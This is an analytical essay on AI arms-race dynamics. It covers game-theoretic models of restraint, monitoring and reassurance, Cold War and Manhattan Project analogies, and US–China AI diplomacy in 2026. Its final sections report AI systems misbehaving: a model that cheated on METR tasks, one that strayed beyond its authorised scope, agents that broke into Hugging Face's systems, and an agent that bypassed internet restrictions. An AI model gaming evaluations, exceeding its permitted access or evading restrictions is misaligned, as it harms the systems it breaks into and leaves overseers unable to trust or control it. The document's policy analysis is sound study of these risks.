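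His solutions change the payoffs. A state could be made to post collateral that it forfeits if it deploys an uncertified system. This would align its incentives with both states' interests, but the collateral would have to be twice the loss from global ruin, which he admits is impossible. Sharing the prize is more practical in theory, though a dominant winner would have to keep its promise to share. In the first example, guaranteeing the second state 44% of the benefits raises the value at which states deploy from 1.25 to 11.25, the best level for the two states together.

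### What each government believes about the prize

θ depends on what governments believe about the prize and the danger, and nobody can measure either yet. Take a government that regards being dominated as equal to extinction, and suppose that it sees a 10% chance of disaster if it races alone. If it places no value on dominating others, the game is a stag hunt. But if it values a safe victory at more than a ninth of what it would lose by being dominated, racing becomes dominant. With a 30% chance of disaster, a safe victory would have to be worth more than 43% of that loss.

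A belief that the winner takes all can therefore turn a trust problem into a prisoner's dilemma, in which reassurance is useless because each side would exploit it. Whether it does depends on why a government wants to win. A government that fears domination has a larger L and needs more reassurance, but it can still prefer mutual restraint. A government that wants to dominate others may have a negative G.

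The tipping results also require that restraint sometimes be the best choice even against a racing rival. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this happens when a catastrophe would do enough harm. In Tan's model, that harm cancels out, so restraint can be dominant only if AGI might not be worth the cost of deploying it. If both governments were certain that AGI was worth that cost, racing could remain an equilibrium at every private signal, no matter how strongly both preferred restraint.

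None of these AI papers uses a global game. Roussel and colleagues treat the cost of catastrophe as an objective number. They leave to future work what each side believes about that cost and about the other side's beliefs. Applying the tipping results to AI is therefore an inference. It combines payoffs from AI race models with effects of private doubt that economists worked out for investors, currencies and armies.

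## What changes when states can watch each other

When two governments race because neither can be sure of the other, whether a clearer view of the rival helps depends on what they see. Learning that a rival has caught up can make the race more dangerous. A rival that visibly stops can end the race, although faster detection does harm in some conditions. What a rival plans to do with a lead is the hardest thing to observe, because a government cannot inspect a decision that its rival has not yet made.

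### How far the rival has got

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models AI developers who choose how much safety to give up for speed. The developers choose only once, so they cannot respond to anything they see a rival do. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies how uncertainty about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety.

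In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let the players watch each other and respond. They begin with Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so," which is how a player in an assurance game would answer. The players in the model are two firms. Fudenberg and Koh suggest in a footnote that it may also fit nations such as the United States and China, but they don't develop that reading. The model is not a global game, because both firms know exactly how dangerous the technology is.

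Both firms advance their technology at the same speed, and a firm that stops can't start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While the leading technology is advancing, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. The hazard rate is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. Once both firms have stopped, the risk of disaster ends and they keep earning from the technology they have built.

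In one example, the firms compete for shares of a prize. Four numbers describe the contest.

- β is the rate at which a firm's own technology enlarges the prize, here 0.3.
- γ measures how strongly a lead raises a firm's share. If γ is 0, the firms always split the prize evenly.
- λ₀ is the hazard rate at the start, here 0.2.
- κ is the rate at which the hazard grows as the leading technology advances, here 0.4.

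When γ is 1, a firm whose rival stands still will go a little further if the proportional gain in its profit exceeds the hazard rate. Against a level rival, the gain is β + γ/2, or 0.8. Against a rival two units behind, it is only about 0.42, because the firm already has 88% of the prize and can't add much to its share.

A leader will accept nearly twice the danger if it learns that its rival has caught up, and will stop sooner if it learns that the rival is further behind than it feared. Accurate news about progress can therefore raise or lower the risk. A policy of publishing capabilities would produce both kinds of news.

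### Why a visible stop can end a race

Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the leading technology can never pass a ceiling. This ceiling is the point where two firms with equally advanced technology face a hazard equal to what either would gain by advancing alone. It is finite if the hazard eventually outgrows the gain from advancing.

Once each firm would want to stop if its rival stopped, either can end the race by stopping, because the other will see it and follow immediately. Each prefers this to continuing, since a longer race brings more danger and a stronger rival. The proof assumes that both firms are rational and know this about each other, but it doesn't require a treaty or a promise.

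In the example, the ceiling is (1/κ) × ln((β + γ/2)/λ₀), where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula gives the following results.

| | Without rivalry (γ = 0) | With rivalry (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on the leading technology | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Hazard rate at the ceiling | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Chance of disaster before the race reaches it | 22% | 78% |

A race that is certain to end can still be very dangerous, because in this model watching each other solves the firms' problem of trust but does not change their competition for shares. If the two firms could sign a binding agreement, they would stop at 1.0 even with γ at 1, because one firm's gain in share is the other's loss and the two cancel out when both advance. Without an agreement, the leading technology reaches at least 1.9 in every equilibrium, which is where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced.

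The result also depends on firms being unable to resume once they stop. If they could resume, the threat of doing so might keep a race going beyond the ceiling. It might also support an earlier halt, since each firm would know that breaking the halt would restart the race. Governments can nearly always reopen a programme, so the ceiling is at best a rough guide for them.

In another extension, the danger persists after development stops because the technology is risky to keep. Stopping then removes less danger, and firms are restrained by how fast the hazard is growing rather than by how high it is. With a discount rate of 0.1, the ceiling in the example stays at 1.0 without rivalry, but with rivalry there is no ceiling. A government that believed it already faced grave danger from AI could likewise see little point in stopping.

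### When the news arrives late

A state might close a secret project without its rival finding out for months. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a random delay between when a firm stops and when its rival finds out. During the delay, the firm that stopped falls further behind, and the rival's work continues to risk disaster. If the average delay is long enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is eventually certain. Equilibria in which both firms stop still exist.

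Their numerical example starts at a point where each firm would stop if the other did. The hazard rate is 1, so a race that continues ends in disaster after one unit of time on average. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, and the discount rate is 0.1. As multiples of current profit, the outcomes are worth:

- 10 if both stop at once;
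- 1.18 if both race forever;
- 0.74 to a firm that stops while its rival races forever.

A firm that stops alone risks 0.44 for a possible gain of 8.8, so it should stop even if its rival has only about a 6% chance of noticing before the disaster. Racing forever is an equilibrium only when the rival takes more than 15 units of time on average to notice, fifteen times as long as disaster usually takes. In this case, rational firms that trust each other's rationality can avoid racing forever even with very poor monitoring.

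At shorter delays, a milder problem remains. Each firm would rather stop second, having gained a little ground, so both may go past the ceiling while waiting for the other to stop. Faster detection shrinks the reward for stopping second. Fudenberg and Koh show that, once detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

### When faster detection does harm

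The analysis changes if each firm suspects its rival may be a "crazy" type that never stops. Among states, the equivalent would be a government determined to win whatever the consequences. Trust here means the probability a firm assigns to its rival being rational.

One firm can stop first and hope that its rival is rational, notices and follows, or both can stop at an agreed moment without waiting for evidence that the other has stopped. With the same payoffs as before, how much trust each approach requires depends on how quickly a stop becomes visible.

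| Average delay | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9% | 30.1% |
| 2 | 8.7% | 17.4% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| 0.5 | 18.5% | 7.9% |

When stopping together needs less trust than stopping first, as in the top two rows, Fudenberg and Koh find three zones.

- If trust is too low for either method, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- If there is enough trust to stop together but not to stop first, there are two equilibria. Either rational firms stop at once or nobody ever stops.
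- If there is enough trust to stop first, two rational firms might still race forever, but the chance of this has an upper limit that falls quickly as trust grows. With a delay of 2 and trust of 50%, the limit is about 4%.

In the bottom two rows, the middle zone disappears, and the trust needed to stop first separates the other two.

Suppose two firms' trust is 8.3%. With a delay of 4, they can stop together. If better monitoring cuts the delay to 2 or 1, neither stopping together nor stopping first works, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. At a delay of 0.5, stopping first becomes worthwhile and the race can end again. The improvement is small at first, since the upper limit on the chance that two rational firms race forever is still about 90%.

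Faster detection helps a firm that stops first, because a rational rival follows sooner. But it undermines an agreed halt. Each firm is tempted to cheat a little by continuing until it sees that the other has really stopped. When detection is slow, waiting for this evidence is dangerous, so a firm with enough trust will stop on schedule. When detection is fast, waiting carries little risk, so both firms keep going and neither sees the other stop.

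The same effect appears in the basic game's terms. A firm racing against a restrained rival now races until it can see that the rival has halted, and G is what the firm gains by stopping on schedule instead. G falls from 5.9 to 1.9 as the average delay falls from 4 to 0.5. The loss from stopping alone, L, stays at 0.44, so θ falls from 0.93 to 0.82.

With these payoffs, inspections pose this problem only for firms with trust between about 7% and 12%. These firms are almost sure that their rival will never stop, and they lose an agreed halt before they gain a reason to stop first. But if the hazard rate is 0.6 instead of 1, so that the danger only slightly outweighs the gain from advancing, the range becomes 34% to 42%, which is a plausible level of trust between rival governments.

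In the model, a signal that the rival has stopped is never wrong, but real evidence of a halt is less reliable. An idle data centre doesn't rule out a second one that is still running, and a government that mistook a slowdown for a stop would itself stop while its rival was still racing.

### Keeping pace with safety

Two months later, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, in which firms can slow down, pause and start again. The players are still profit-seeking firms, and this is not a global game either. Fudenberg and Koh mention US-China competition in a footnote as a possible application.

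Each firm chooses a speed between zero and a maximum at every moment. Safety work, including technical research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. There is no danger while the leading AI is at or behind the level safety work has reached. Beyond that level there is a hazard, which may grow as the AI gets further ahead, and a pause removes it only once safety has caught up. Firms are pacing, which corresponds to restraint, when they advance together at the level of safety work, and racing when they always go at full speed.

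Let g be the speed of safety work as a share of the maximum, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers that profit. In the simplest case, the hazard is the same everywhere beyond the line. The last column uses invented yearly figures, with g and α at 0.5 and b at 0.3.

| Hazard rate | Which pattern can be an equilibrium | Range in the example |
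|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − b) | Only racing | Below 0.10 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing | 0.10 to 0.25 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing | Above 0.25 |

These results apply when firms respond only to their current positions, not to how they got there. When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

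Below the lower cutoff, both firms earn more when both race than when both pace, so they have no reason to coordinate on pacing. This comparison counts only the firms' profits. If a disaster would also hurt other people, the public might want pacing at hazards where the firms prefer to race. Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the safety line would slow down for a while even if it expected its rival to race forever, so permanent racing can't be an equilibrium.

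Between the cutoffs, a leader's choice depends on what it expects the firm behind it to do. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader is at the safety line and its rival is slightly behind. The leader does best to wait if the rival will start pacing once it catches up. But if the rival will race past, the leader gets 0.3448 from racing at once and 0.3396 from waiting. That 1.5% difference is enough to start a race that both firms would prefer to avoid.

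The three ranges resemble those of θ in the basic game. But the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have no private estimates of the hazard, so the model's results can't show whether there is a tipping point between the cutoffs.

Faster safety work makes pacing easier because it reduces what a firm gives up by staying at the line. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.10. At a hazard of 0.15, where both pacing and permanent racing were possible before, permanent racing is now ruled out. A higher hazard also favours pacing. So does patience if the hazard grows with distance, because patient firms care more about the dangers they would meet later in a race.

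### What happens behind closed doors

Pacing lasts in the middle range because a firm that speeds up will provoke its rival to race. That threat is weaker if a firm can speed up in secret. To study this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm keeps a system internal for a fixed time before deploying it. The system earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed. The firm can race unseen during that time and keep the resulting lead after its rival responds.

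With the invented figures above and a discount rate of 0.3, pacing can last only if the hidden period is short enough.

| Hazard rate per year | Longest hidden period that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None |
| 0.12 | About 8 months |
| 0.15 | About 22 months |
| 0.20 | About 4.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any length |

At a hazard of 0.15, a firm that cheated for the full 22 months would gain a lead equal to 11 months of work at top speed. If it cheated for longer, the lead would be worth more to it than continued pacing. Secrecy does the most harm when the danger is just high enough to make pacing worthwhile, because firms have the least to lose from a race at that level.

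Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator such as METR working inside the company. Inspectors in national laboratories would be the equivalent for states. This openness makes pacing possible but not certain, because mutual racing remains an equilibrium however briefly progress stays hidden.

In the later model, shorter delays never hurt pacing, whereas in *Racing to Ruin* they could destroy an agreed halt. That harm came from doubt about whether the rival would ever stop, which the firms in the later model do not have. Governments that deeply distrust each other may be closer to the situation in *Racing to Ruin*. The later model also optimistically assumes that a hidden system is harmless until its release. A system that escaped control inside a laboratory would be dangerous before any rival knew it existed.

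### Promises about how a winner will behave

Even if two governments could see into every laboratory, they would still not know what the winner would do afterwards. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. The restraint they mean is in how a country uses its lead, not in how fast it develops AI. They want to avert a preventive war by a rival that expects to be at America's mercy. A decisive advantage may not be possible, but a rival might attack because it believes one is.

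In Patell and Guest's game, the United States is either aggressive or restrained, and only the United States knows which. It sends its rival a signal that may be costly, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost, using categories from the political scientist Kai Quek.

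| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Building a military base abroad |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Running that base |
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | Losing its reputation after a public pledge |
| Reducible cost | At once, with money back if it keeps its promise | Leaving assets with a third party |

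Suppose that each side would lose 20 in a war and that the rival would lose 50 if exploited. Suppose also that exploiting its advantage is worth 100 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained United States would then accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid war. An aggressive one would accept up to 120, because avoiding war would also let it exploit its advantage. An aggressive state would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained one would, so the rival cannot use that cost to tell which type it faces. Instalment costs fail as a signal for the same reason.

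A decisive advantage reverses the logic of Kydd's risky concessions, because the aggressive state now has more to gain from being trusted. Some familiar gestures of goodwill may therefore become less convincing when a rival most needs reassurance.

Tying its hands with a promise can work for the United States if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 100. Even an aggressive United States would then keep its word, so the rival would have no reason to attack, even though it still couldn't tell which type it faced because both types would make the promise. If the penalty were only 60, an aggressive state would make the promise, break it and still gain 40.

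The usual penalty for cheating is a damaged reputation, and Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough on its own. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. Other governments normally punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate later, but a state with a decisive advantage might not need their cooperation.

A reducible cost is more promising because a state that broke its promise would lose something tangible. The United States, for example, could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. This penalty doesn't depend on angry voters, but it has to be larger than the gain from domination, and Tan's collateral has the same problem. An aggressive state might also take the chips back by force, but it would have to do this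 just as it attacked its rival, before the host could destroy them.

Two further problems affect all four signals. A penalty that looks huge today could be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made far richer. And no government can bind its successors, while even the same leaders may want different things once they have overwhelming power.

A state could most surely reassure a rival by making domination impossible, for instance by building AI systems that lack the necessary abilities or refuse to use them. Patell and Guest call such measures foreclosure guarantees. Nobody yet knows how to make AI systems refuse reliably. The rival would also have to verify that the systems it knows about are safe and that no others exist, which might mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States. Even a harmless-looking system could help invent a weapon or build a successor without the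 same limits.

### Enough reassurance to prevent an attack

A rival can hold back without being certain that it is safe. In the example, it attacks only if it thinks the chance of being exploited is above 40%, because it loses 20 from a war and 50 from being exploited. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would then get one, and a 60% chance that the United States would use it to exploit the rival. The chance of being exploited is then 18%, so the rival waits.

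If AI progress raised the first two figures to 90% each, the risk would be 49% and the rival would attack. Reassurance that cut the chance of exploitation from 60% to 45% would lower the risk to 36% and prevent the war. This is the strongest argument for the modest measures that Patell and Guest recommend, which are sustained diplomacy, respect for other countries' sovereignty in the documents that define how AI systems should behave, and a stronger role for Congress in any decision to strike first. None of these would satisfy a rival that was sure of American dominance and hostility. A state can give private assurances whether or not it means them, but regular contact could show whether a rival was becoming more frightened.

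Some of these measures could backfire. For example, the United States might promise more oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI. Rivals could take this as a sign of good intentions or as a hint that such weapons were on the way. If they took it as a hint, they would think it more likely that a decisive advantage was close, which could cancel out the benefit of the promise.

A government may also be unsure how much it would gain from winning. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, model a confrontation in which each side chooses how far to escalate before giving way, while a disaster may strike first. Giving way safely is worth 1, and the extra benefit of winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. If neither side knows more than that, the confrontation ends peacefully 29% of the time. If each privately learns its own benefit, the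 figure rises to 53%, even though neither learns anything about the other. Because one concession is enough to end the confrontation, a side's discovery that it has little to gain helps peace more than a discovery that it has a lot to gain hurts it. But if only one side becomes better informed, a small improvement in its information can make peace less likely when the two sides didn't start out alike. The model also assumes that the two benefits are unrelated. Two governments judging the same AI technology would probably have estimates that rise and fall together, and Sorokin and Winter make no claim about that case.

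## Public signals of AI progress and how governments have reacted

News about a rival can change the course of a race only if governments act on it, and the weight they should give it depends on its accuracy. Twice in the twentieth century, the United States badly overestimated a rival's progress on a weapon, and both times it kept building its own after learning the truth. Unlike missile counts, which were secret, AI test scores are public, but they can be just as hard to interpret.

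### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviets were pulling ahead in long-range missiles, a supposed lead they called the missile gap. The declassified estimates, the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) and Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* show how the official figures changed.

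| Date of the American estimate | Soviet ICBMs around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 possible |
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| Later in 1960 | About 50 (Army and Navy) to 200 (Air Force) |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (Air Force: about 50) |

The estimate of 10–25 in the last row comes from the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). It implies that the February 1960 figure was about ten times too high, and the CIA later decided that even 10–25 was too many. Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the government on nuclear war, recalled that the 1961 estimate gave the Soviet Union exactly four ICBMs, against about forty American ones. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) repeats the figure of four, but the declassified estimate doesn't contain it. According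 to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the Soviet Union had deployed two ICBMs by the end of 1960 and never had more than the United States during the supposed gap.

American analysts could follow Soviet test launches, but until 1961 they had not positively identified any Soviet ICBM deployment complex. They based their estimates partly on what they thought Soviet planners would want, such as enough missiles to destroy American bomber bases. They also refused to take the lack of evidence of deployment as a sign that there was none. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, wrote in February 1961 that his colleagues would have preferred to give no numbers, but that the threat was too important to leave out. British analysts had much the same raw intelligence but came closer to the truth about ICBMs because they started from different assumptions.

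The National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1959), issued two months late in February 1960, looked fairly precise. Every agency thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to have more than 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. But the agencies shared most of their evidence and assumptions, so they erred in the same direction, and their agreement was only weak evidence that the estimate was right.

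The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented about later years. He expected the Soviets to have 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964, partly because he thought they would fear a desperate American first strike and want enough missiles to rule it out. Schelling had described this kind of reasoning in 1958.

President Eisenhower had more reassuring private information. U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union, and an aide had shown him that an earlier scare about Soviet bombers rested on false assumptions about factories. A chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan in Bird and Bird's collection describes him as secure in resisting the alarm. But he could not mention the flights, so Congress and the public had to rely on leaks and Soviet boasts. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He told his son that the number of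 missiles mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power.

The gap became an election issue. In a 1960 Senate speech quoted in Time's *Defense*, John F. Kennedy said, "We are facing a gap on which we are gambling with our survival." According to the National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment*, his opponent, Richard Nixon, would not rebut the charge because doing so would have revealed American spying.

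The tipping model predicts that a frightening public report will push both sides towards racing by more than its contents alone would justify. After the Soviet launches of 1957, the United States started or sped up about a dozen programmes for strategic attack, which fits this prediction. The Soviet response fits less well. American intelligence later concluded that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first ICBMs while they developed a better one.

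If there is only one equilibrium, good news should reverse the effect of bad news. In 1961 the US estimate of Soviet missiles fell by about 90%, and the United States then publicly declared its lead in a speech. According to Reeves's *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, the speech was really meant for Khrushchev. Yet the United States still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs. A model with two equilibria allows for this, because nothing in it brings states back to restraint once they are racing. But if one version of the theory fits a country that stops and another fits a country that continues, the episode is a weak test of the theory.

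Domestic politics explains much of the story without any tipping. The Air Force stood to gain money from high estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave low ones. Democrats wanted an issue to use against Eisenhower's party. Commercial interest also played a part. An executive at Convair, which built the American Atlas missile, told the CIA that the agency had missed many Soviet tests. A government that wrongly expected hundreds of enemy missiles might also have built more of its own without considering what the Soviets expected it to do.

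### A rival that had already given up

Fear of a German atomic bomb led scientists such as Leo Szilard to press for an American one. In June 1942, as the American effort was growing, Hitler decided against a crash programme. His advisers expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere.

The Americans did not know this. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, sent a team called the Alsos Mission to find out how far the Germans had got. By November 1944, the team's head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. The news had taken 29 months to arrive, but it still came eight months before the first American test, as Goudsmit notes in a passage quoted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission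 seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*.

The work continued anyway. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left before Christmas 1944 because he had joined only to deter Hitler, but few of his colleagues questioned whether to go on. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalls Groves remarking over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though he was writing from memory and did not claim to have the exact words.

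According to planning documents cited in *"Always" the target* (Makhijani, 1995), military planners apparently considered and rejected Germany as the first target as early as May 1943. The scientists Makhijani interviewed had not known this. The planners may still have feared a German bomb, because they could have wanted a weapon to deter Germany without planning to use it there.

In a stag hunt, a state that learns its rival has stopped should stop too. The United States did not, which suggests that G, the gain from holding back against a restrained rival, was negative. The war with Japan and the prospect of rivalry with the Soviet Union gave it reasons to want the bomb even if no other country had one. The project was also expensive, costing about 0.4% of the country's economic output in 1944, and its leaders wanted a result that would justify the spending.

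Slow or secret news does not fully explain the decision. Few people knew of Goudsmit's finding, but everyone knew that Germany had surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. The case provides little evidence about tipping, because the two countries were at war and mutual restraint was never a realistic choice. It does show that a project begun out of fear can acquire other purposes and continue after the fear ends.

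### How noisy are AI scores?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

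In June 2026 METR published three time-horizon figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The model had cheated on some tasks, and the figure depended on how METR scored the cheating. If time horizons doubled every four months, the interval for Claude Mythos Preview would cover about eleven months of progress, and the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol would span more than eighteen months.

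The ARC Prize Foundation tests whether models can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), it reported two scores for the model on the same day, 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around it and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The foundation uses the lower score to compare the model with others, but a company seeking customers has an obvious reason to quote the higher one.

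In global games, noise is a random error whose typical size everyone knows. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview roughly reflects this kind of error. The other differences come from choices about how to run and score a test, so repeating the test would not remove them. Two governments could read the same report, rely on different figures, and each wrongly assume the other had used the same figure as it did. A published score is therefore not always a public signal in the theory's sense.

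Ordinary noise should make public reports less dangerous, as long as governments allow for it. In the earlier example, the public report had a standard deviation of 0.2, and a fall in the report from 0.50 to 0.40 raised the private reading needed for restraint from 0.50 to 0.81. With a standard deviation of 0.4, the same fall raises it only to about 0.53. The danger is greater when politicians treat a rough figure as exact, as many did with the missile estimates.

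A government could not determine θ even from an exact test score. If a model could break into computer systems on its own, officials might conclude that a lead would be decisive, which lowers θ, or that rushing was dangerous, which raises it. The same result could therefore frighten one government into racing and another into holding back.

Published scores also leave out models that companies have not released. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that an unreleased model had written. A foreign government can infer from such a release that the products it can test lag behind the best system, but not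 by how much. Theoretical models of hidden progress suggest that this uncertainty makes it harder for rivals to keep pace with each other peacefully.

A rival can also look more advanced than it is. Missy Cummings, an AI researcher cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that countries can easily fake AI advances, which could lead others to spend heavily on copying something that may be impossible. Satellites eventually exposed Khrushchev's missile bluff by photographing the places where the missiles should have been, but a false claim about software would be harder to disprove.

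### Talks and chip controls in late 2026

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that the United States and China would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), were almost identical, except that the American one used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

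The next day Trump said that the United States would not slow down, and on 29 September he promised never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*. He was also reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the purpose of the dialogue on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said it was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. If they came to trust the same tests, each would also know what evidence the other was looking at.

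Six days later, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organisations could rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent added that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

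On 20 November Trump went further, announcing that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of the technology. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. In the same briefing he promised to keep pushing for new data centres in the United States and to penalise companies that built them abroad. He and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

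### Did either government tip?

In about eight weeks, Trump went from reluctance about guardrails to announcing them. The tipping model predicts a sudden move towards restraint if the year's AI news convinced both governments that haste was dangerous, and his change of tone looks a little like one. It also predicts faster racing if the news convinced them that a lead would be decisive, and the new chip restrictions look like that. Because the model can explain both, neither is strong evidence for it.

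The agreements also don't cover the choice the model is about. A rule that humans must take part in military decisions limits how armies use AI, and an incident channel helps after something has gone wrong. Neither limits how fast a country develops the technology. The guardrails might, but nobody can judge that until the two governments specify them.

Domestic politics offers a simpler explanation for the change of tone. Technology outages in the United States had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters from both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited growth in data centres. A promise of guardrails responded to some of this discontent, and it committed Trump to nothing as long as it contained no specifics. It also gave him something to announce after a trip that produced few firm results.

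Commercial interest affects chip policy. The commerce secretary favoured selling American chips to China, while Bessent took a harder line. Trump said he would accept selling none, but warned that China would then make its own. The government tightened the rules during a political backlash over its ties to the chipmaker Nvidia, so it may not have chosen the timing out of fear of Chinese progress.

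The public record so far best fits the explanation that the United States had already decided to race. Trump had long argued that regulation would help China lead, and Bessent described a technological lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government that had already decided to race would accept only agreements that did not slow it down, and nothing the two countries had spelled out by late November would do so. China's intentions are harder to assess. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy because China was building its own, but a country could build its own chips either to race or to avoid depending on a rival.

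Modest agreements might still make later ones easier. George Chen, a consultant quoted in The Straits Times article *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, suggested that the two countries might build trust by starting with something relatively easy. He was talking about farm trade, but Heinemann and colleagues found a similar effect in the laboratory, where groups that began with an easier game cooperated more in a harder one.

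### Pauses by companies

Some AI companies voluntarily slowed down in 2026. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). In September it announced a broader pause in work on its most capable models after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions (Press Trust of India, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic (2026) said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

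The companies paused without requiring their rivals to do the same. In terms of the basic game, each acted as though restraint was briefly its best choice whatever the others did, because its own systems had become a danger to it. Concern about lawsuits, regulators or customers would have had the same effect. The pauses are therefore weak evidence about whether the companies would trust each other to keep to a long halt, and no evidence about whether the American government would accept one. A foreign government could still mistake one company's pause for a national slowdown, or suspect that secret work was continuing.

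### Looking for a threshold

To find a tipping point in history, a researcher would need to know roughly what each government thought θ was before and after some piece of news, and would need a comparison case, such as a similar pair of rivals that received different news. If two states race both before and after a frightening report, a researcher cannot tell from their behaviour whether θ was just below the tipping point all along or so low that no news could have stopped them. A sudden change of policy is somewhat more informative, but an election or a scandal in the same month could also have caused it.

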